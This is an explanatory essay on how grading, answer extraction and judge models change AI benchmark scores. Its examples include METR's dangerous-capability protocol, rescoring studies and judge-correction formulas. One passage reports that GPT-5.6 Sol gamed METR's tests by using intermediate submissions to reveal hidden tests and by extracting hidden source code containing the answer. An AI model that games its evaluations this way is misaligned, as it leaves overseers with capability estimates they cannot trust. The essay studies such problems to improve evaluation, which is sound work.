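The scoring formula in METR's protocol makes it possible to work out how much is at stake. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, each taking people about four times as long as the one below. It averages the model's success rates within each level, adds up the seven averages to get $L$, and converts the total to hours:

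$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}$$

In one of METR's examples, the success rates are 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their sum, $L$, is 3.34, so $H$ is about 1.7 hours. If, at each level, spurious failures spoiled 12% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, $L$ would fall to 2.94 and $H$ to about 59 minutes. METR suggested one hour as a very conservative threshold, below which releasing the model, using it or scaling it up fourfold seemed unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. So a 12% rate of formatting errors and crashes, which might not matter much in a ranking, could make a worrying result look reassuring.

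METR wrote in 2024 that it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure are natural clusters or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It has since sorted failed runs of GPT-4o along similar lines, but does not appear to have published revised guidelines. The central claim is testable. If refusals are spurious, a little training on one kind of task should remove them on other kinds too, and the model should then succeed about as often as it does on comparable tasks it never refused.

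The guidelines also cover misleading failures in more detail than misleading successes, which have since caused METR considerable trouble. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model sometimes used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code containing information about the expected answer.

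METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures. This gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate by an order of magnitude, beyond the range in which METR considers the test reliable. Neither number is clearly the reachable capability, because we can't tell from a run that ended in cheating whether the model could have done the task honestly. An evaluator worried about hacking might also count extracting the hidden code as a relevant success in itself.

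### Performance as users would meet it

When testing a model it is about to deploy, a firm shouldn't repair failures that its customers will run into. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* gives a reason of this kind for one of its scoring decisions. The paper introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks whose questions are labelled by subject, skill and cultural focus, and its prompts asked for the final answer in a LaTeX box. It marks Gemma's unreadable Korean answers wrong on the grounds that, if the model is poor at following Korean instructions, Korean users will meet the same weakness.

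The argument is sound within limits, but the strict rule was harsher than most Korean users would be. It failed nearly all of Gemma's Korean responses because they had no box, though a person can understand "the correct answer is B" in Korean without one. When the team improved the extractor's rules for finding unboxed answers, Gemma's failure rate fell to 1.14%. In another breakdown in the same paper, neither method found an answer in 43.40% of Gemma's Korean responses, so the exact share without a recoverable answer is doubtful. By either figure, though, the strict rule missed an answer in more than half of the responses.

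The team then read 160 of the remaining failures across all the models and found a valid answer in only two. The others contained irrelevant explanations, repeated answer choices or no answer. These would be useless to a customer too, so a user-facing score should count them as wrong.

The rescoring hardly affected the ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new orders of models was 0.99, where 1 means the same order, and most of the small difference came from Gemma. The strict rule had been good enough for comparing the models as a group, but it would have badly misled someone thinking of using Gemma in Korean.

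If the firm's own software has to extract the answer from a box, a missing box gives the customer an error message, and the evaluator should count a failure. If the customer reads the text directly, the evaluator should accept any clear answer, boxed or not.

The mixture of questions should also match what users will ask. For an English legal chatbot, BenchHub gave equal weight to legal questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on this mixture, whereas the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B had led on a general one. For an agent that teaches mathematics to Korean students, the weights were 0.6 for mathematics, 0.1 for education and 0.3 for questions specific to Korea. A score weighted this way is closer to performance in use than a general score is. It doesn't replace a trial with real users, because the weights are guesses about what the job involves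 and the questions still come from benchmarks rather than from customers.

### One hundred runs and three scores

Here is an invented example. An agent attempts 100 software tasks once each, and somebody reads every log to find out what happened.

| What happened | Runs | Fixed automatic grader | Reachable capability | User-facing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 58 | right | right | right |
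| Correct but badly formatted | 12 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Refusal | 6 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Test environment crashed | 5 | wrong | right | dropped |
| Passed by looking up the answer | 4 | right | wrong | wrong |
| Wrong answer | 15 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Score | 100 | 62% | 81% | 58 of 95, or 61% |

The fixed grader passes the 58 correct answers and the four look-ups because it checks only the answer, not how the agent got it. Everything else scores zero, including the crashes. This is acceptable for a ranking if the other agents crash and misformat their answers about as often and have the same opportunity to look things up.

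For reachable capability, the evaluator treats bad formatting, refusals and crashes as spurious and counts all 23 of those runs as successes. The case for counting them is strongest for the 12 badly formatted answers, because the log contains the correct work. An attacker with a copy of the model could probably train the refusals away. The crashes are no evidence about the agent either way. The look-ups count as failures because an attacker facing a real target won't find a stored solution to it. The evaluator should be able to point to the look-up in the log, just as METR asks for specific evidence of memorisation before anyone excludes a task with a high score.

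The 81% figure is generous because it assumes that the agent would have succeeded in all 11 runs that ended in a refusal or a crash. In the other 89 runs, it honestly solved 70 tasks, or 79%. At that rate, it would have solved about nine of the 11, for a total of about 79%. But the tasks it refused may well be harder than average, and only rerunning them would show whether they are. The four look-ups could make the figure too low, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had not found the answers. If all 15 of these runs are treated as unknown, the reachable score is between 70% and 85%.

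The user-facing rule drops the crashes on the assumption that they came from test equipment that no customer will use. If the product will run on the same equipment, the crashes should stay in, and the score becomes 58%. Refusals count as failures because the customer hasn't got the work done. The badly formatted answers fail because, in this example, the firm's software has to read them. If people read them instead, 70 of 95 runs succeed, or 74%. The look-ups fail again because customers' problems don't come with stored answers. A public solution that the agent found on the web would be different if the product included web search, since a customer might be happy with it.

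The fixed grader and the user-facing rule give nearly the same result, 62% and 61%, but this is a coincidence, because they treat nine of the runs differently.

The choice of rule can also change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose a second agent gets 66 correct answers, two correct but badly formatted ones, one refusal, five crashes, no look-ups and 26 wrong answers. It scores higher than the first agent under the fixed grader (66% to 62%) and the user-facing rule (69% to 61%), but lower on reachable capability (74% to 81%). The firm should therefore buy the second agent, even though the safety evaluator should worry more about the first.

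### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Honest rules can give the same 100 runs anything from 58% to 81%, so an evaluator can look at the scores first and then choose a purpose that justifies the one they prefer. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) describe 44 questionable practices that fall short of fraud but can undermine reported results, and they trace many of them to the pressure to report a record score. For dangerous capabilities, developers are instead under pressure to report a low score. METR's protocol warns that developers might construct new evaluations to produce the result they want, and *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* acknowledges that people could use its custom test sets to selectively report favourable rankings.

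The usual reply is that evaluators can set the rules using separate development tasks. In the example, they would first run the agent on perhaps 40 other tasks, read the logs for formatting errors and refusals, and write down how to treat each before starting the 100 test runs. They couldn't choose a rule for its effect on the test score because they wouldn't have run the test yet.

Under METR's guidelines, in rough outline, evaluators keep fixing failures on the development tasks until no spurious ones remain and they have dealt with every other major type. If new types keep appearing, they may stop after the five most important. In the final test, they repair only spurious failures and any other types they decided in advance to repair. An outside reviewer can then read the logs and check that every run marked as a failure has an explanation and falls into a permitted category. Keeping the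 test tasks private also helps, and METR suggests using the public part of its task collection for development and the non-public part for the test.

This leaves some discretion. A new kind of failure may first appear in the final test, and somebody then has to decide whether it is spurious or real while knowing how the decision will affect the score. METR partly addresses this by restricting the direction of late changes. If removing or repeating runs because of spurious failures makes the score significantly lower, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. For a leaderboard, the temptation is to inflate the score, so the sensible restriction would be that late changes may not raise it. Rejecting the look-ups in the example lowers the score of a possibly dangerous agent, so the decision needs evidence from the logs, not just a suspicion.

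Development tasks can also mislead if they differ from the test or if the evaluators tune the agent too closely to them. METR recommends comparing the agent's development and test scores. If the agent does much better on the development tasks and fails in different ways on the test, the elicitation may not have carried over. Evaluators can check this by running a less tuned version of the agent to see whether it does better on the test.

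Choosing a rule early doesn't make it the right rule, however. A developer could commit to the fixed grader months in advance, follow it exactly, and present 62% as evidence that an agent is not very dangerous. On Kane's account of validity, the mistake would be in the inference from the score to the claim, which assumes that refusals and bad formatting would also stop an attacker. Evaluators can make such mistakes easier to catch by publishing the number of runs in each category along with the score. Readers with a different purpose can then use the six counts in the table to calculate a different percentage.

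## Rescoring the same stored outputs under different rules

The 100 runs in that example are invented, but evaluators can make the same comparison with real records. They store what a model wrote, apply two scoring rules to it and compare the scores. The outputs are identical, so the whole difference comes from the rules and none of it from chance variation between runs.

Rescoring stored outputs can test only the steps that follow the model's output, which are extraction, grading and averaging. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) separates rescoring from tests that change a prompt or a token limit. Those tests require new outputs, so the measured effect includes everything else that changed in the outputs. For example, one cybersecurity benchmark stopped the model at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 produced before giving any answer. Removing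 that stop and related restrictions raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Rescoring could not have raised it, because the stored outputs were empty.

Suppose the extractor finds no answer in a share $f$ of the outputs, and the fallback marks a share $q$ of those right. Compared with counting them all as wrong, the fallback adds $f \times q$ to the model's accuracy. If a model always answers in the expected format, $f$ is zero and the choice of fallback doesn't affect its accuracy.

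### When the extractor finds no answer

In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Ahmad Hasan and Jonathan Lwowski used this design on eight benchmarks with questions about images. They ran five open models, each small enough for one 16 GB graphics card, and stored one output per question. They scored the outputs with each benchmark's released code, then again with unreadable outputs counted as wrong, and compared the two scores.

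One question in MMAD, a benchmark about inspecting industrial parts, asks whether a part is defective, with the options Yes and No. A model replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's fallback picks the option whose spelling is most similar to the response, with no minimum similarity. Here it picked "Yes", which happened to be correct.

The table gives each benchmark's fallback and the most it added to any model's score. The model that gained the most was always Llama-3.2-11B-Vision or Pixtral-12B, except on MathVision, where the fallback added nothing for any of the five models.

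| Benchmark | Fallback in the released code | Largest addition | Unreadable outputs for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | option with the most similar spelling | 22.0 points (Llama) | 37% |
| OmniMedVQA | option with the most similar spelling | 8.3 points (Pixtral) | 39% |
| PMC-VQA | option with the most similar spelling | 9.7 points (Pixtral) | 61% |
| MMMU | random option | 8.7 points (Llama) | 21% |
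| ScienceQA | random option | 30.3 points (Llama) | 84% |
| POPE | "yes" | 2.5 points (Pixtral) | 5% |
| MathVista | a language model extracts the answer, then most similar spelling | 1.7 points (Pixtral) | 4% |
| MathVision | wrong | 0 | 54% to 69% |

On 1,670 MMAD questions, Pixtral scored 65.6% with the released fallback and 44.4% when unreadable outputs counted as wrong. Llama's score fell from 74.1% to 52.2% with the same change. The other three models answered with clean letters, so their scores didn't change, and testing only those three would have given no reason to suspect the fallback.

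MMAD's prompt tells the model to answer with the option's letter. Pixtral failed to do so on 489 questions, once replying "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The 16-token limit might have caused these failures, so Hasan and Lwowski generated new outputs with a limit of 64. The fallback still added 18.3 points for Pixtral and 17.1 for Llama.

The size of the effect depends on $q$ as well as $f$. On MMAD, 29% of Pixtral's answers were unreadable, and the fallback marked about 72% of those right because it favours "Yes", the more common correct answer. On MMMU, a test of university subjects, 27% of Gemma-4-E4B's outputs were unreadable, but picking options at random added only 4 points.

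Rescoring didn't change MathVision's score because its released code already counts unreadable outputs as wrong. Its extractor may still have missed correct answers in the large share of outputs it couldn't read. MathVista is better evidence that a fallback can be made harmless. Its spelling match would have added 10 points if applied directly to the models' responses, but it added only 0.9 because a language model extracts the answer first.

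Changing the fallback alone did not reliably change the ranking of the five models. But it distorted their scores, which matter to someone deciding whether a model is good enough to inspect parts in a factory.

### What the models had answered

The 22-point gap shows that the fallback matters, but both scores could be wrong. To find out what the models had answered, Hasan and Lwowski took 110 MMAD outputs without a readable letter, half from Pixtral and half from Llama, and added 20 ordinary outputs as controls. Readers saw the question, the options and the full response, but not the correct answer or any rule's result. They recorded which option the response gave as its answer, by letter or in words, or noted that it gave none or contradicted itself. Two people agreed on 38 of the 40 outputs they both read, and a judge model's labels matched the human ones on 127 of the 130.

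The models committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 outputs. In 17%, they gave the correct answer in words, such as "No." The released fallback marked 72% of the outputs correct, while the letters-only rule marked none correct. If these outputs are typical, crediting correct answers in words would give the two models an average score of about 54%, compared with 48% under the letters-only rule and 70% under the released fallback. The letters-only score on MMAD was therefore much closer to this estimate, but finding that out required reading the outputs.

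On PMC-VQA, which asks about medical images, the released rule made the opposite mistake. Its spelling match runs on every response, not just those where the extractor found no letter, so it can replace a letter that was extracted correctly. For Llama, it replaced a correct letter with a different option on 153 of 600 questions. Filling in missing letters added 2 points to Llama's score and replacing extracted ones took away 21, which left the official score 19 points below plain extraction. In a sample of 48 Llama outputs labelled by the judge model, the released rule missed 15 correct answers and credited four that Llama hadn't given. The correct score therefore can't be assumed to lie between the two scores.

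Scoring by option probabilities avoids the extractor, but it can be skewed by a model's preference for a particular letter. On OmniMedVQA, another medical benchmark, Llama gave the letter A the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, though A was correct on only 29% of them. It scored 40.3% by this method and 56.5% with the benchmark's own fallback. Berriche and colleagues found large gaps in both directions on RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probabilities and 45.7% from generated answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9% respectively. These comparisons use two different records of a model's behaviour rather than one record scored in two ways.

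### Correct answers that the extractor misread

The fallback is used less often when the extractor can read the answers that are there. ScienceQA's extractor accepts only answers of the form "The answer is B." Llama usually wrote "The answer is (B)." The extractor failed on 507 of Llama's outputs, 460 of which contained the version with parentheses. The official code gave Llama 44.8%, and about two thirds of that score (30.3 points) came from the fallback's random picks. When Hasan and Lwowski accepted both formats and counted the remaining unreadable outputs as wrong, Llama scored 74.3% and moved from last of the five models to fourth.

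An extractor can also misread a model that follows the format perfectly. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gave a readable letter on every MMAD question, so the fallback was never used. But its reasoning repeats the list of options, so its outputs contain several letters. Of the 13 scoring scripts in MMAD's release, eleven take the last letter and two take the first. The model scores 78.4% when the last letter is taken and 68.9% when the first is. Taking the last letter is right here, since it matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 outputs checked. The choice hardly mattered for the five original models, because only 19 of their 8,350 MMAD responses contained two option letters. Scoring code written for short answers can become unreliable when models start to show their reasoning.

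These models are small, and one might expect leading models to be safe from such problems. Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026), in *The IOL-AI Challenge*, found otherwise. They tested 15 models on new problems from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad, where contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The scoring code compared answers with the key by position, so one missing or extra line could make every later answer wrong. The score combined exact matches with partial credit for matching characters. The team then cleaned up the stored outputs, for instance by removing item labels, and scored them again:

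| Model | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

The clean-up moved Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team sent the two highest-scoring leading models to the olympiad's jury, so the jury graded Gemini instead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Simple statistics about format wouldn't have predicted which models gained. Before the clean-up, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol both used the expected line format on 92.9% of tasks, but one gained 14 points and the other gained none.

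The jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 79.5 out of 100 and Gemini 60.5. These marks are closer to their scores after the clean-up than before it. This only weakly supports the clean-up, because the jury also marked explanations and gave the weaker systems much lower marks than the automatic scoring did. Sánchez and colleagues tuned the clean-up on older linguistics problems but describe some of its rules as post hoc, so it may suit some models' outputs better than others'.

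Misreading outputs does the most harm in an experiment when it affects one condition more than another. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, studied whether a wrong answer earlier in a conversation misleads a model. In a side test with the small model Qwen3-4B, 154 of 400 responses were marked correct without a wrong hint, and none of 400 were marked correct with one. Every response marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a citation marker, which the prompt had asked for but the scoring code treated as part of the answer. When the marker was deleted, all 800 responses were scored correct. The apparent loss of accuracy came from the hint's effect on whether the model included a citation.

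The main search experiments had milder versions of the problem. The agent Nemotron put its final answer line in bold in 23 of 203 completed runs, and the scorer rejected the bold marks. Accepting them raised the number of correct runs from 21 to 25 out of 52 in the condition where the agent received the decisive passage, but no comparison changed direction. In a smaller test, six answers such as "115 students" failed because the answer key had only the number. Pagadala and colleagues kept the original strict labels and reported the corrected counts separately, so readers can see how much the scoring rule affects the results.

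The most extreme examples are poor guides to the usual size of these effects. RedSage-Bench calculates three scores from the same outputs and doesn't identify a main result. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when its output had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when the output only had to begin with that answer. But among the eight models that Berriche and colleagues found to be affected, the median difference was 1.3 points.

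### Leaving unreadable answers out of the average

Berriche and colleagues audited 23 tasks and ten models, and some of the largest score changes from rescoring came from changing which answers counted in the denominator. One task asks a model to match a description of a software vulnerability to a type of underlying weakness. Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only two of the 1,000 questions. Both were right, and the released code excludes unreadable answers, so it reports 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

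AthenaBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, has a task in which models rate the severity of vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. It converts the average error $d$ into a percentage:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{7.7}\right)$$

The released code ignores ratings it can't parse. When Berriche and colleagues assigned those ratings the maximum error of 10 instead, Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to zero, and the median drop among affected models was 55.9 points.

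The replacement rule, which counts every unreadable rating as an error of 10, is also debatable. A score of 85.4% corresponds to an average error of about 1.1, and an average error of 7.7 gives a score of zero. A model with that accuracy would therefore score zero if about 74% of its ratings were unreadable, even though the rest were as accurate as before. Excluding unreadable ratings lets a model score well from a few easy questions or lucky answers, but this replacement treats a missing rating as worse than almost any guess. A reader would learn more from the score on readable ratings together with the share that was unreadable.

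### Training gains that come from a change of format

An extractor that accepts only boxed answers can also distort a comparison of a model before and after training if the training changes where the model writes its answer.

Lyu measured this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. If the trained model also does better on general multiple-choice tests, researchers tend to conclude that what it learned carries over to other subjects. Lyu generated outputs from each base model and its trained successor, then scored them with extractors copied from public code and with a fixed extractor that reads a stated answer either in a LaTeX box or in the text. The format gain is the part of the reported gain that the fixed extractor doesn't find:

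$$D = g_{\text{reported}} - g_{\text{fixed}}$$

In one comparison, on 500 science questions from the benchmark ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B gained 30.6 points when scored with an extractor that reads only boxed answers, but 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. Format accounted for the other 20.8 points, or 68% of the boxed-only gain. Across three benchmarks and four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points with the boxed-only extractor and 4.0 with the fixed one, so format accounted for 82% of the boxed-only gain.

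The reason is that, among the general multiple-choice outputs the fixed extractor could read, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. On free-form mathematics problems, nearly all the readable outputs contained a box both before and after training, and there was almost no format gain under the extractors that read only boxes.

Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its design could have produced the result. As a check, language models read a sample of 2,720 responses without seeing the correct answers or knowing which model had written each one. By their readings, format accounted for 77% of the gain. No person read the responses, but the readings suggest that the fixed extractor was not especially biased against the trained models. In the ARC-Challenge example, it overstated the gain from training because it missed many of the base model's answers.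 On the 80 questions sampled from that comparison, both models were 90% accurate by these readings, so the trained model may not have improved on these questions at all.

Other public extractors gave very different gains on those ARC-Challenge outputs. One that also looks for letters in the text gave a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" gave a loss of 1.8 points. Across all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the median gap between the largest and smallest gains was 15 points.

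The 82% doesn't apply to published results in general, because Lyu chose the prompts and paired box-reading extractors with benchmarks whose makers don't use them. The pool also included only comparisons that showed a clear gain, and including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. The developers of three of the four trained models evaluated them with a script based on an extractor that also reads letters in the text, and for that extractor Lyu puts the share at 56%. On a larger pair, with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the share was only 2%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The larger base model already put nearly every answer in a box when asked. A developer can check for this before training by measuring how many of the base model's answers the extractor finds.

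### Which rule is right

Rescoring measures how much the scores from two rules differ. To decide which rule is more accurate, someone has to establish what the model answered, which Hasan and Lwowski estimate takes about one person-day per benchmark. Even careful reading can't show what a model would have answered if it had been run differently. Gemma-4's original outputs on the weakness-matching task scored 100% or 0.2%, depending on the denominator. When Berriche and colleagues ran the model again with standard settings and used a judge model to read the answers, it scored 70.9%. Because both the outputs and the way of reading them changed, the new score doesn't show how many correct answers the original outputs contained.

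People may also agree on what the model answered but disagree about the score. On a task that asks which hacking group carried out an attack, Qwen3.6 scores 32% if it must name the right group and 62% if naming a related group also counts. An analyst who wants a list of suspects might accept the related group, but one about to publicly accuse a group should not.

As with Gemma's Korean answers, whether to penalise a formatting error depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks was meant to measure compliance with an answer format, so they accept any clear answer.

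Some scoring rules are wrong regardless of which capability is being measured. Of the 110 MMAD outputs that people read, 17% gave the correct answer in words. Those should count in a test of visual inspection, but might not in a test of whether factory software can use the output. The other 83% didn't give the correct answer in any form. The released fallback marked 72% of the outputs right, so at least 55% of the outputs received credit they shouldn't get in either test.

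A gain is harder to classify when it comes from the model answering more often. In a pilot on MMLU with a different prompt, Lyu found no readable answer in 45% of a base model's outputs and 24% of its trained successor's. Among the readable answers, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. The gain was 12.4 points under the fixed extractor, and Lyu's method counts it as real because the trained model did state more correct answers. A user would notice the improvement, but it is weak evidence that training on mathematics taught the model anything more about law or biology.

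## Checking graders and answer keys against expert judgement

Hasan and Lwowski checked MMAD's scoring rules against labels from people who had read the outputs. Evaluators can check any grader this way, including a judge model. But the check is reliable only if those people, and any answer key they rely on, are right.

### A grader's two error rates

To validate a grader, an evaluator draws a sample of the outputs it has marked. Experts then label each one as right or wrong without seeing the grader's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of correct responses that the grader marks right, and specificity is the share of wrong responses that it marks wrong. Here is an invented sample of 200 responses:

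| Experts' label | Judge model marks right | Judge model marks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Wrong (100) | 15 | 85 |

This judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, and it agrees with the experts on 180 of the 200 responses, or 90%.

That 90% sounds good, but a useless judge can match it. If 180 of the 200 responses had been correct, a judge that approved everything would also have agreed with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

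$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge and the experts gave their verdicts independently, each approving at their actual rates. In the table, the experts approve 50% and the judge 55%, so $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.8. The judge that approves everything has a kappa of 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and concluded that uncorrected agreement, the usual check, systematically overstates how well judges tell good responses from bad.

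Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. If the judge in the table kept the same error rates on a sample with 180 correct responses, its agreement would rise to 94% but its kappa would fall to 0.71. Kappa is useful for showing when high agreement is little better than chance, but correcting a score requires the judge's two error rates.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in a judge's sensitivity and specificity. A stricter judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 would also be 90% accurate on the balanced sample. But a model that is right half the time would score 45% with the strict judge and 55% with the lenient one. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found much larger shifts when ten reasoning models graded 600 question-answer pairs. The judge's design rarely changed its accuracy, but detailed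 prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A judge's score adds together the correct responses it accepts and the wrong ones it lets through:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

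Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to judge models. For the judge in the table, an observed rate of 55% means a true rate of (0.55 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.85 − 1) = 50%.

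The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.8, models with true accuracies of 50% and 90% score 55% and 87%, so a gap of 40 points is measured as 32. This judge overrates models whose true accuracy is below 75% and underrates those above it.

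The error rates are estimates, so they add uncertainty to the corrected score. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, 200 expert labels split evenly between right and wrong responses would leave a margin of about 5 points either side of the corrected 50%, even if the judge had graded an unlimited number of responses. With 1,000 graded responses, the margin is about 6.4 points. If experts had marked 200 randomly chosen responses and no judge had been used, the margin would have been 6.9 points, so the judge improves precision very little in this case.

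Lee and colleagues made the same comparison with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judge models they tried was accurate enough to improve on using all the human labels for direct evaluation. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Checking a grader on a small sample is especially risky when the thing being counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming the same error rates. If GPT-5.4 had called 5% of a large set similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%. With one mistake on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead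 of three, the corrected figure would be 4.6%, and with five it would be below zero.

### Comparing two models

A judge may accept wrong answers from one model more often than from another because of their style. Suppose a second model is also right 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are more polished, so the judge's specificity on them falls to 0.75. The second model then scores 60% and the first 55%, even though they are equally accurate.

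Correcting both scores with the grader's error rates on the first model's responses increases the false lead to six points, because the second model's corrected score becomes (0.60 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.8, or about 56%. Bringing that score back to 50% requires the grader's specificity on the second model's responses. Evaluators therefore need labelled responses from each model they compare, which doubles the labelling for a pair.

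*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how poorly an LLM judge can perform in practice, using a comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
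| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

PPI++ starts from the accuracy on the human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average scores on the test responses and on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, which limits the error a poor judge can introduce. Here PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its confidence interval excluded the true value.

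On mathematics questions, the judge was better, and the gap between its J values for the two models could have been due to chance. The models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead, but Gemma was 4.6 points behind on the raw scores and 8.9 points behind after the shared correction. Both intervals excluded zero. So when two models are close, finding no clear difference in the judge's error rates isn't enough to justify applying the same correction to both. When J is low or differs between models, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than picking whichever estimate looks best.

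Changing the judge sometimes has less effect. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared results from 53 models and rescored four safety benchmarks with a second judge model. The statistics that depended on those benchmarks changed by at most 0.06; one correlation went from −0.42 to −0.48. This is reassuring about conclusions based on those statistics, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

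### Matching rules and judge models against labels

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared graders on 36 open models' answers to 15 benchmarks. They asked the models to end each response with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. One grader extracted that answer and applied a matching rule suited to the benchmark. The others were judge models and a small text classifier that they trained for grading.

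The reference labels came from a large judge model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which saw the correct answer. Eleven people produced 3,212 labels as a check and agreed with it 97.5% of the time on average. The table gives the range of each grader's accuracy against Nemotron's labels across the 15 benchmarks:

| Grader | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction and matching rule | 67.0% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3 14B as judge | 80.9% | 99.1% |
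| The team's classifier, 210 million parameters | 88.2% | 99.7% |
| JudgeLM 33B, a model trained for grading | 31.8% | 85.3% |

Evidently, not every language model is a good grader, and high agreement with the labels on one benchmark doesn't show that a grader is good. BLEURT, an older neural measure of text similarity, matched 80.0% of the labels on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, but only 15.1% on the much easier ARC-Easy. We would expect this pattern from a grader that rejects nearly everything, since most answers on a hard test are wrong.

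The matching rule mostly failed by rejecting correct answers, and this affected some models more than others. It understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points and lowered its average rank among the 36 models by about 18 places. Gemma-3 4B rose six places, although its accuracy hardly changed. Almost all of Qwen's loss came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match to the key. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, nearly all from answers that the extractor couldn't find.

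These results are strong evidence against the matching rule, whose errors are far larger than the 2.5% disagreement between Nemotron and the human labellers. They are weaker evidence that the classifier beats Qwen-3 14B, because the team trained the classifier on about a million of Nemotron's labels and then tested it against more of them. Copying Nemotron's mistakes therefore raises the classifier's score.

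### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge's error rates measured with one prompt may not hold for another. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judge models 880 items that people had already labelled. Each item came with two instructions meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also saw the same wording twice. They measured how much less often a judge's verdicts matched across wordings than across repeats, so that ordinary run-to-run variation would not count as an effect of wording.

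| Task | Average loss of agreement | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points | 45.2% |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 | 96.0% |
| Choose the better of two responses | 4.5 | 89.2% |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 | 89.9% |
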